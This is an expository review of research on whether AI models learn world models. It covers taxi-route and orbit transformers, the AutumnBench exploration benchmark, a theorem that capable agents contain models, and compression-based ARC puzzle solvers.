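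The random-walk model still produced legal routes 74% of the time when the chance of a detour was 75%, but only 51% of the time when the experimenters always forced the turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. This model had far more training data than the shortest-path model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on noisy shortest paths had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and performed no better on detours. Random walks include many turns that lead away from the destination, which a driver on a shortest path never makes.

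Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of points and used an algorithm to find streets that would make those routes possible, choosing real streets wherever it could. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

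The researchers found the same pattern in Othello and in seating puzzles. A network trained on championship Othello games failed immediately when they forced moves on it, while one trained on artificial games played almost perfectly. They gave the seating puzzles to eight language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, where the best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5. Current models may do much better.

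### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses, but this did not explain why the orbits had that shape. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

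They then trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system. A model that had worked out the role of gravity should need few examples, but its forces were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One of them was

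$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which ignores the distance altogether. A formula search always returns something, so the exact formulas mean little. But the same search did find Newton's law in the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

To see what a model had learned instead, the researchers further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real ones. Training on next moves puts little immediate pressure on a network to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves, even if the games will soon diverge.

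### Why the orbit model missed the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute gravity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

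The network then predicted well, but it still favoured Kepler's approach. When it could see 100 past positions, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, these results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. For short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

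$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + \frac{F_t}{m}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the planet's position, $m$ its mass and $F_t$ the force on it. The force is thus a natural quantity to compute from two positions, while a long record makes it easier to fit an ellipse.

The network with the longer record made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A test on these orbits would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in truly new situations, but they didn't test this. Their data were also simpler than those in the 2025 study, with a single planet and a sun whose mass never changed.

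### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the taxi result more directly in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the random-walk model and found what they call a highly faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited that activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position in most trials, so it was using this information to choose its turns. The map was somewhat less clear for streets. When they activated an intersection in the network and gave the model a move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets.

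Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's failures to losing track of its current position. The model represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on unusual routes the signal for the current position weakens until the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so confusing them often still produces a legal next turn, which helps explain how next-turn accuracy can stay high while the model briefly has the wrong position. When they artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of fully legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

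They also dispute what the compression check measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes with a shared end point, and the network had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, including 94 that failed the check. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still almost always had the right position at the start of the continuation. A low score may therefore reflect errors later in the continuation rather than a failure to recognise the place.

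This objection is convincing for the random-walk model but not for the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively. Even an accurate internal map doesn't help a passenger if the model loses its place on it. The distinction between having a faulty map and losing one's place matters mainly to developers, because a model that loses its place needs training on unusual routes more than further training on the street plan.

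Some of the original failures also came from stopping the training too early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and produced legal routes 85% of the time under heavy random detours. Another model, trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, which encourages it to summarise the history, scored 0.71 on compression and 95% with detours. A third model, which predicted several turns ahead, also reached 95% with detours but scored only 0.64 on compression, so the compression score is an imperfect guide to robustness. Next-turn accuracy could not distinguish the models because all of them scored 100%.

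### Errors that the average hides

Next-step accuracy has this blind spot because it is an average over the histories that occur in the test data:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_h P(h)\,e(h).$$

Here $P(h)$ is the share of history $h$ in the data and $e(h)$ is the model's error rate after $h$. If an agent or an experimenter starts to act differently, $P(h)$ changes, and a rare error may become common.

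Beckmann and colleagues measured such a change. In the training data, only 0.1% of positions came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. When they asked for rides between randomly chosen points, the share was 5.4%. Suppose a model makes an illegal turn in 10% of these positions and nowhere else. Its next-turn accuracy would fall only slightly, from 99.99% on the training routes to 99.46% on the new ones. But if the errors were spread evenly over rides of 60 turns, the share of rides with at least one illegal turn would rise from 0.6% to 28%.

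Developers often compare language models by log loss, which uses the same weights. A mistake that adds 10 bits to the loss at one step in a thousand raises the average by only 0.01 bits.

An agent that plans with its model may even seek out the model's errors. Suppose a mouse's model wrongly predicts that a certain kind of wall gives way when pushed. If no mouse in the training records ever pushed such a wall, the mistake doesn't affect the model's average score. But a mouse that plans with this model will head for the wall, because the model predicts a short cut through it to the cheese.

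Information can also matter at only one step of a long task. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent in a small grid world that sees an early cue about where the goal is and needs it again only at the end. A network trained only to predict kept its observation error below 0.01 when predicting up to 20 steps ahead. Over those 20 steps, however, a linear probe's accuracy at recovering the goal fell from 95% to 42%, and the rate of wrong final choices rose from 5% to 55%.

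Zhou's remedy resembles predictive state representations. During training, a simulator runs tests from pairs of histories, and the network learns to distinguish two histories if their test results differ. After 20 imagined steps, the probe could still recover the goal more than 80% of the time, and the agent made the wrong final choice less than 10% of the time. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any point, and someone must choose the tests with the task in mind. When Zhou left out the test that reveals the goal, success with goals in new places fell from 80% to 41%.

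Testers can reduce the problem by choosing the histories themselves, as Vafa and colleagues did with their detours, or by letting the agent explore before they question it, as AutumnBench does. Forced detours are easy to arrange on a street map because a computer can list every legal turn. No such list exists for the open web or a kitchen, so the tester has to guess which unusual situations an agent's actions will lead to.

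## Explore first, then answer questions: AutumnBench

Instead of choosing difficult histories for an agent, testers can let it explore an environment freely and then question it about what it learned. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, turn this idea into a protocol named WorldTest:

1. The tester tells the agent what kind of task it will face, such as noticing a change in the rules, but gives no details.
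2. The agent explores the environment without any reward. It can return the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester picks the details of the task and builds an altered copy of the environment, with a goal and a time limit.
4. The agent acts in the copy, and the tester scores only what it does there.

The agent never has to describe its world model, so people and programs can take the same test. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, where every move counts, exploration doesn't lower the score, so an agent gains nothing by stopping early. One weakness is that the agent knows the kind of task in advance and can limit its exploration to what that task requires. Revealing the kind of task only after exploration would be a stricter test of general understanding.

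### Questions that past play can't settle

Warrier and colleagues want to ask about the environment as a whole. They define an *environment-level query* as a computable function

$$q: \mathfrak{M} \to \mathcal{Y},$$

where $\mathfrak{M}$ is the set of possible environments and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible answers. "Can the mouse get from this room to that one?" is such a query. "How much cheese did the mouse find?" is not, because the answer depends on one particular game.

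A record of past play can't settle an environment-level query if two environments fit the record but give different answers. Suppose a mouse has walked around for 200 steps without pressing a red button. In one world the button opens a passage to a closed room, and in another it does nothing. The 200 steps would be the same in both worlds, so they can't show whether the room is reachable. The mouse has to press the button while it can, or guess from what other buttons do. A test of next-step prediction on recorded games, like the one on taxi routes, doesn't cover what the button does if no recorded player pressed it.

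### Three tasks in each world

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 × 16 cells. Some resemble Atari games or Nim, and others imitate plant growth or sandcastle building. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the 43 worlds. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait. It sees only the colours of the cells, so timers and other variables may be hidden. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129.

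Warrier and colleagues illustrate their worlds with a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The player moves a grey probe among three treasures, not all of them visible. A blue bar in the top row grows with the distance to the nearest treasure, but its length is often wrong by one cell. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns its cell gold. The three kinds of task could look like this:

- **Filling in hidden frames.** The agent watches a recorded game in which part of the grid is covered towards the end. The bar shrinks as the probe approaches the covered area, and the player clicks on a cell there. The agent has to choose the right picture of the covered area from six options. If it understands the bar and the clicks, it will look for one with gold in that cell.
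- **Spotting a rule change.** The agent plays, and at some point the bar starts to ignore treasures that the player has already found. Next to a treasure, the original rules allow one to three blue cells. If the bar shows five beside a gold cell, the rules have changed. The agent must name the first step at which its observations would have been impossible under the old rules, so a bar that is only one cell too long doesn't count.
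- **Planning.** The agent gets a picture with gold in a cell that is still black, and has to make the grid match it without using the reset. It should click on that cell.

Hidden frames and planning score 1 or 0. For a rule change at step $t^*$, the agent gets full marks for naming that step or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier one. A later answer $t$ scores

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178, \qquad x = \frac{t}{t^*}.$$

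If the change comes at step 20, an answer of 18 scores 0, an answer of 40 scores 0.71, and an answer of 60 scores 0.44. A late answer always scores at least about 0.20, so an agent that isn't sure when the change came should guess late.

### Scores of people and models

The original study tested 517 people and five language models. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The last row of the table gives results for a program that acts at random for up to 1,000 steps.

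| Player | Hidden frames | Rule change | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random play | 16.7% | at least 16% | 39.9% |

The random program's score for rule changes is a calculation. Random play triggers the change in 80% of these tasks, and if the program then always named its last step, it would earn at least 0.2 on each of them, or at least 16% overall. Three of the six models scored less than that. All five models from 2025 also scored lower than random play on planning. These models probably took far fewer than 1,000 steps, so they may still have understood the worlds better than the program did. But an agent can evidently earn a good part of the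 planning score just by taking enough random steps.

People scored 90.2% overall and beat the five original models in every world and on every kind of task. The human score for each task is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who tried it, rather than a typical person's score, because the researchers reasoned that many participants recruited online make little effort. If only five of the 20 solve a planning task, the human score for it is 100%. Models got a single attempt at each task, so a model that solved every task 30% of the time would score 30%. If it made enough attempts and was scored the way people were, it would get about 100%. Like ARC-AGI-3's human baseline by move count, the human score depends heavily on which attempts the testers use.

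Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, compared with 27.5% for o3, and there appear to be no published AutumnBench results for newer models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires an agent to work out the rules of unfamiliar grid games, have risen steeply since then, so the human lead on AutumnBench may have shrunk a great deal or disappeared.

### Resets and waiting

The 2025 models explored differently from people. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it, as a careful experimenter would to see what a single change does. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence of actions, the average similarity between actions before and after a reset was 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

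Each world is a short program with rules of the form "if this happens, do that". People triggered 92.5% of these rules while exploring, compared with between 69% and 83% for the models. For four of the five models, scores were significantly higher in worlds where the model had triggered more of the rules, though the correlations were modest (0.31 to 0.40).

Warrier and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' low scores. The models designed poor experiments, because they treated keys and clicks as informative but seldom treated resetting or waiting that way. They also kept their original beliefs when the test contradicted them. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on a world with a blue cell that moves by itself illustrate the first problem. Claude pressed the arrow keys, watched the cell move and concluded that "left" moves it right and the other three keys move it left. Its exploration notes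 don't mention waiting, which would have exposed the mistake at once. It first saw the cell move without input during the test.

The comparison is uneven on this point because people played in real time, at three to eight frames per second, and the software counted every moment of inaction as waiting. Anyone who paused to think would have seen the blue cell move, whereas a model had to choose to wait. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't prove resets cause better scores. An experiment could test this by requiring a model to reset and wait at set intervals.

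### How many questions of each kind

AutumnBench has 43 tasks of each of its three kinds, so each kind counts for a third of the total. If the designers had written three planning tasks per world instead of one, planning would count for 60%. Gemini 2.5 Flash currently leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by about half a point, but if both models scored at the same rate on the added planning tasks as on the existing ones, Flash would trail Pro 17.6% to 20.0%.

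Zhou points out the same effect in the tests used to train agents in small simulated worlds. Each world has 100 tests, each with a weight of 0.01. In the grid world, 30 tests combine six starting conditions with five ways of acting. The other 70 are extra variants of random walks, which carry 70% of the weight because they are easy to generate. Zhou repeated the training with equal weight for each family of tests. Success with goals in new places only fell from 79.8% to 78.7%, so the weights mattered little in this case.

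The choice of worlds has a similar effect. In 25 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds, something visibly moves by itself, but only two have a hidden process, such as a timer. An agent that can't cope with hidden processes would therefore lose at most about 5% of its score. A designer who considers hidden processes important can write more worlds that have them, or average the scores within each family of worlds before combining them.

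### Why capable agents must contain a model

AutumnBench tests prediction and action separately, which would be unnecessary if one guaranteed the other. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that there is a guarantee in one direction. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They assume the following:

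- The environment has finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action and never change.
- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then push it and see it open", or a choice between several such sequences.
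- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. A tester can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of one half and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 101 sub-goals. Making the goals about four times as long halves this limit.

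The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. The tester gives a mouse a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left and then see the door open at most 10 times in 100 pushes, or step right and then see it open more than 10 times. A capable mouse steps right, because more than 10 is far more likely. If the dividing line is 50, it steps left. By trying every number in between, the tester finds that the mouse switches at around 30 and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time. The tester can work this out from the mouse's choices even if nothing in the mouse's design looks like a model.

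The guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that only pursues outcomes one step ahead. Richens and colleagues construct one that always acts optimally, but nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events, and it doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Real agents also don't succeed at every goal of a given length. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model if the agents did well on average.

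Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. For these agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because tossing a coin between the two options already achieves at least half the best possible chance of success. Oddly, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden world at all. There is also no time limit, and moving at random is good enough once the agent has made its first choice. The result could be false with a time limit, which AutumnBench and most practical tasks have.

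### Knowing the rules without playing well

The theorem doesn't imply the reverse, that an agent with a good model acts well. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the exact code of every AutumnBench world, and it still scored clearly lower than people on all three kinds of task. Its weakness was the search. In planning, it predicted the effect of each action correctly but searched at most 10 steps ahead, so it could miss any goal that needed more.

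Robotics researchers face this problem with models that predict by generating video. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models help an agent move through simulated buildings and control a simulated robot arm. The agent proposes several plans, the model generates a video of each plan's likely outcome, and the agent carries out the most promising one. It then observes the actual result and plans again. The benchmark scores the agent's success on four tasks: recognising partly hidden objects, finding the place where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building and handling objects.

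Video models generally helped. In object recognition, success rose from 50.3% without one to 64.8% with the best commercial model, and the agent needed about four steps instead of six. But the models with the best-looking videos didn't reliably produce the most successful agents. It mattered more whether a video followed the proposed action, for example by showing the camera turning left when the agent planned to turn left.

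Further training on actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion weights raised a simple agent's success in object recognition from 39.0% to 60.6%, and one with 14 billion weights raised it to 63.0%. *WorldArena* (2026) likewise found that the commercial models with the highest visual scores had only a limited advantage on measures specific to robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that visual plausibility is a weak proxy for usefulness in control.

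These results are weaker evidence against prediction than they may seem, because a video can look good and still be inaccurate. A model that turns the camera the wrong way has made a bad prediction, but a measure of visual quality doesn't count that error.

### Training on the wrong predictions

Developers sometimes train an agent to predict the next observation, in the hope that it will also act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the accuracy of those predictions matters. They trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. They rewarded one copy for predictions that resembled the true next observation, a second for predictions that resembled an observation from a different moment of play, and a third by coin toss.

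| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| For matching the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| For matching a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on wrong observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but solved three times as many tasks in one attempt. Training on correct observations instead raised the share of tasks solved by less than three percentage points. In these tests, the game listed the possible actions at each step. Without the list, the copy trained on correct observations solved only 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, while the other two models each solved over 14%.

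Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better predictions. All three trained copies compared more options before acting and got stuck in loops far less often. They also failed to carry out any action on only 14% to 20% of steps, down from 63%. A developer who compared only the first two rows would probably have credited the whole gain to a better world model.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. These agents failed most of their attempts, so they were far from the broad competence it assumes. The experiment also graded the predictions the model wrote down, whereas Richens and colleagues infer an agent's predictions from its choices. A model trained to write wrong predictions might still act as if it knew the right ones. To find out, a tester could offer the trained copies either-or goals like the mouse's and compare the probabilities implied by their choices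 with the predictions they write.

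## Choosing the shortest explanation: puzzle solvers built on compression

After exploring a world, an agent can usually explain what it saw in several ways, and the explanations may disagree about what will happen next. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is a rule for choosing among them. As *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* puts it, the best theory minimises the sum of two lengths, that of the theory and that of the data encoded with its help. For data $D$, we pick the hypothesis

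$$H^* = \arg\min_H \big[L(H) + L(D \mid H)\big].$$

Suppose the log of a mouse's game has 100 steps with four possible outcomes each: the mouse moves, hits a wall, slides or finds cheese. A 60-bit rule predicts every outcome except two slides. Adding a clause about wet tiles lets the rule predict those slides too, but makes it 90 bits long.

| Account of the log | Rule | Everything else | Total |
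|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all outcomes | 0 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Short rule, two exceptions | 60 bits | 17 bits | 77 bits |
| Longer rule, no exceptions | 90 bits | 0 bits | 90 bits |

Each exception takes about 8.2 bits to encode, 6.6 to identify which of the 100 steps it was and 1.6 to identify which of the other three outcomes occurred. MDL therefore selects the 77-bit account, which treats the slides as accidents. If wet tiles cause the slides, the mouse will predict wrongly on every wet tile it meets.

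More data would reverse the choice. If the slides continue at the same rate, a log of 200 steps contains four of them, at 9.2 bits each. The short rule then needs 97 bits in total, while the longer one still needs 90. The general reason, given in *Hodology* (2020), is that a rule's length stays fixed while a better fit saves more bits as the number of runs grows.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) also connects these lengths to probabilities. It defines the length of a hypothesis as minus the logarithm of its prior probability, so the hypothesis with the smallest total is the most probable given the data. In the 100-step log, the short rule's total is 13.5 bits smaller, which corresponds to odds of about 12,000 to 1 in its favour. Those odds are high for a log with two unexplained slides, and they depend on the language in which we write the rules. In a language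 with a short word for "wet tile", the longer rule might take only 70 bits and have the smaller total.

### One puzzle at a time: CompressARC

The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are a natural place to try this approach. Each cell has one of ten colours, so *MADIL* (2025), a solver based on minimum description length (MDL), counts 3.3 bits per cell, or 332 bits for a 10 × 10 grid plus a few for its size. A short program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs removes the need for most of the bits used to describe the outputs, and the solver can run the same program on the test input. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) had already proposed this method. Finding the program is hard because the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length.

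Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, avoid searching through programs one by one. Their system, CompressARC, trains a small neural network on a single puzzle, including the test input but not its answer:

1. The system draws random numbers from a bell curve whose position and width it can adjust.
2. A network with 76,000 weights turns them into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the unknown one.
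3. The system adds up two costs: the bits needed to specify the random numbers, which rise as the curve departs from a standard one, and the log loss on the colours of the known grids.
4. It adjusts the curve and the weights to lower the total, and repeats this 2,000 times.
5. It reads its answer off the unknown grid.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of computing per puzzle. A more ordinary network, trained in the same way on one puzzle's examples, solved 0.75%. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

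In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. Liao and Gu looked at where the trained system stored information about the puzzle. Of the 18 groups of random numbers, 14 ended up carrying no information. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of those four groups also lost its information, and the system then usually failed.

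CompressARC's code is longer than this suggests, because the two terms leave out the network's weights, which Liao and Gu treat as a constant. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while a puzzle with three worked examples has seven known grids, which take at most 21,000 bits to list. Liao and Gu also count colour errors more heavily because this worked better, so the total is not an exact code length.

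Much of the relevant knowledge is built into the design of CompressARC's network. Its layers treat all colours alike, handle flips and rotations, and can shift patterns by one cell. Liao and Gu call the architecture heavily engineered. CompressARC itself learns from one puzzle, but they studied hundreds of training puzzles to improve its design.

### All the puzzles at once: Vakde's transformer

Mithil Vakde (2026), in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on many puzzles together. The training set included the worked examples of the test puzzles, but not their answers. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing together took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and cost 67 cents. The model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

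All puzzles share the network's weights, and each puzzle also has its own small set of learned numbers. In terms of description length, the weights encode what the puzzles have in common only once, and the extra numbers encode what is specific to each. When Vakde removed this sharing by training the model on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, the score fell to 20%. Critics objected that a solver would not normally receive all its test puzzles at once, and Vakde accepts this point.

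In November 2025, Vakde argued in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* that solvers left three sources of data uncompressed and that compressing each would necessarily raise their scores. The later results don't support this well. An earlier version of the model learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, while the 44% version predicts only the outputs. The 44% version had worse log loss in both training and testing, yet it solved more puzzles. Vakde had also changed other things between the two versions, but when the newer one was set to predict inputs as well, it scored about 40%. With 400 puzzles, a difference of four points could be luck, but compressing the inputs brought no visible gain. How the network represents positions mattered far more. The score dropped to 24% when Vakde gave each cell a place in one long sequence instead of three-dimensional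 coordinates.

### AlexNot: short programs without a neural network

In December 2026, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presented AlexNot, a puzzle solver that uses no neural network. It runs an evolutionary search for programs that best compress a puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts such as movement and counting. A person can read every program it finds, and it produces a range of answers with approximate probabilities.

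| System | What it compresses | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle, including the test input | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on a graphics card |
| Vakde's transformer | The example outputs of all puzzles together | 44% | 7% | 67 cents for the whole ARC-AGI-1 run |
| AlexNot | One puzzle, as a readable program | – | 13.33% | 30 processor-seconds, or $0.000035, per puzzle |

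In Case and Danger's comparison with the top three teams in the 2025 contest, AlexNot scored slightly above the third team, at less than 1/5,000 of the winner's cost. The comparison is rough because AlexNot was tested on public puzzles and the teams on private ones. Contest entries from 2026 such as Frieder's used a large language model and solved far more of the puzzles. AlexNot is evidence that a very cheap search for short programs can solve some unfamiliar puzzles, but not that it can compete with large models.

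AlexNot and the system that won in 2025 together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The 2025 system won with a score 7.5 points lower, but that score came from the final private puzzles, so the difference doesn't measure exactly what AlexNot added.

### Schema: programs that must fit every observation

Programs can also describe games whose rules an agent has to discover. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which a language model writes down its understanding of a game as a program. The program takes the current observation and an action, and predicts the next observation. The harness then uses it in three ways:

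- It replays the whole history through the program and shows the model every step where the prediction was wrong.
- It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, at no cost in real moves.
- It carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as an observation differs from the prediction.

On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, a general coding harness that also lets it run code and keep notes. With Schema, it finished all 183 levels using 57% as many moves as the human baseline. The games are public, but the comparison at least uses the same model and the same games.

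Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose, 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without the planner and 52.4% without the move-by-move check. With only ten games, the order of these four results may be partly luck. In one game without the replay check, the model revised its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

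Schema's programs are compact, but the harness never rewards shortness. It accepts any program that matches the whole history. For the mouse's log, it would reject the 60-bit rule on its own and accept the 90-bit rule, but it would also accept a plain list of all 100 outcomes. In practice, a list is useless for planning and fails on the next new move, so the model has reason to write something general. Requiring a perfect match also suits games without chance. If the mouse sometimes slipped at random, only a program that memorised the slips could match every observation, while MDL would let us treat them as exceptions.

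### Method, score and explanation

Compression can be a way to solve a test, a way to score it or an explanation of why a solver did well. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. CompressARC uses compression to find answers, but its benchmark score depends only on how many grids it gets right. A solver that got 21% of the puzzles right would rank above CompressARC even if it wrote enormous programs.

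The Hutter Prize, which inspired Liao and Gu's work, rewards whoever compresses a file of Wikipedia text the most, whether or not the winning program can do anything else. A compression score can rank systems differently from a test of success, as log loss and puzzle scores did for Vakde's two versions.

Liao and Gu, in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, conclude that lossless compression while solving a puzzle is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". Their comparison with the ordinary network can't establish this, because that network lacked CompressARC's special layers as well as its objective. A better control would keep the layers but remove the penalty for encoding the random numbers, so that the network still had to fit the known grids but no longer had to do so concisely. If the score stayed near 20%, the layers would account for most of the success.

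### Why a short rule might generalise

One argument for short rules is that there are few of them, so one that fits the data is less likely to do so by accident. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time fits 440 independent examples by luck with a probability of $0.9^{440}$. Even with $2^{60}$ possible 60-bit rules, the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is below 1%. For 90-bit rules, keeping that chance below 1% takes about 640 examples.

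This calculation depends only on the number of candidate rules, so any equally small set would have the same guarantee if we fixed it in advance. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses, as *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* recounts. To justify preferring short rules in particular, we also need a reason to expect that the true rule is short.

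Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction builds in this expectation. It uses every program whose output begins with the observations so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Combining the programs' forecasts using these weights gives the probability of the next observation. Unlike MDL, the method never selects a single hypothesis, so a program 30 bits longer than another still contributes, with about a billionth of the other's weight.

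Solomonoff also proved that these forecasts approach the true probabilities. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that observation $t$, which is either 0 or 1, will be 1, and let $M_t$ be the forecast. If some program of $K$ bits computes the true probabilities, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

The total expected error over an endless sequence thus depends only on the complexity of its source, as *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) stresses. For a 90-bit source, the limit on this total is about 31. A forecast that is off by one half adds 0.25, so the limit allows about 125 such errors, which is no guarantee for a log of 100 steps. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which favours the theory, accepts that other methods may do better on short sequences. It also says the theory's main drawback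 is that no computer can carry out the full calculation.

### Bennett's objection: the weakest hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that, among the hypotheses that fit the known examples, the best choice is the one that rules out the least, rather than the shortest. The *weakness* of a hypothesis is the number of complete outcomes it allows. A short statement such as "all things are blue crabs" can rule out far more than a long one.

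Bennett proves that the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. In the proof, each extra outcome that a hypothesis allows outside the known situations doubles the number of tasks it fits. In one of the paper's examples, two hypotheses give the same correct answers in the known situations. The first is one symbol long and allows two outcomes, and the second is two symbols long and allows four. The second fits four times as many tasks, but MDL would choose the first because it is shorter.

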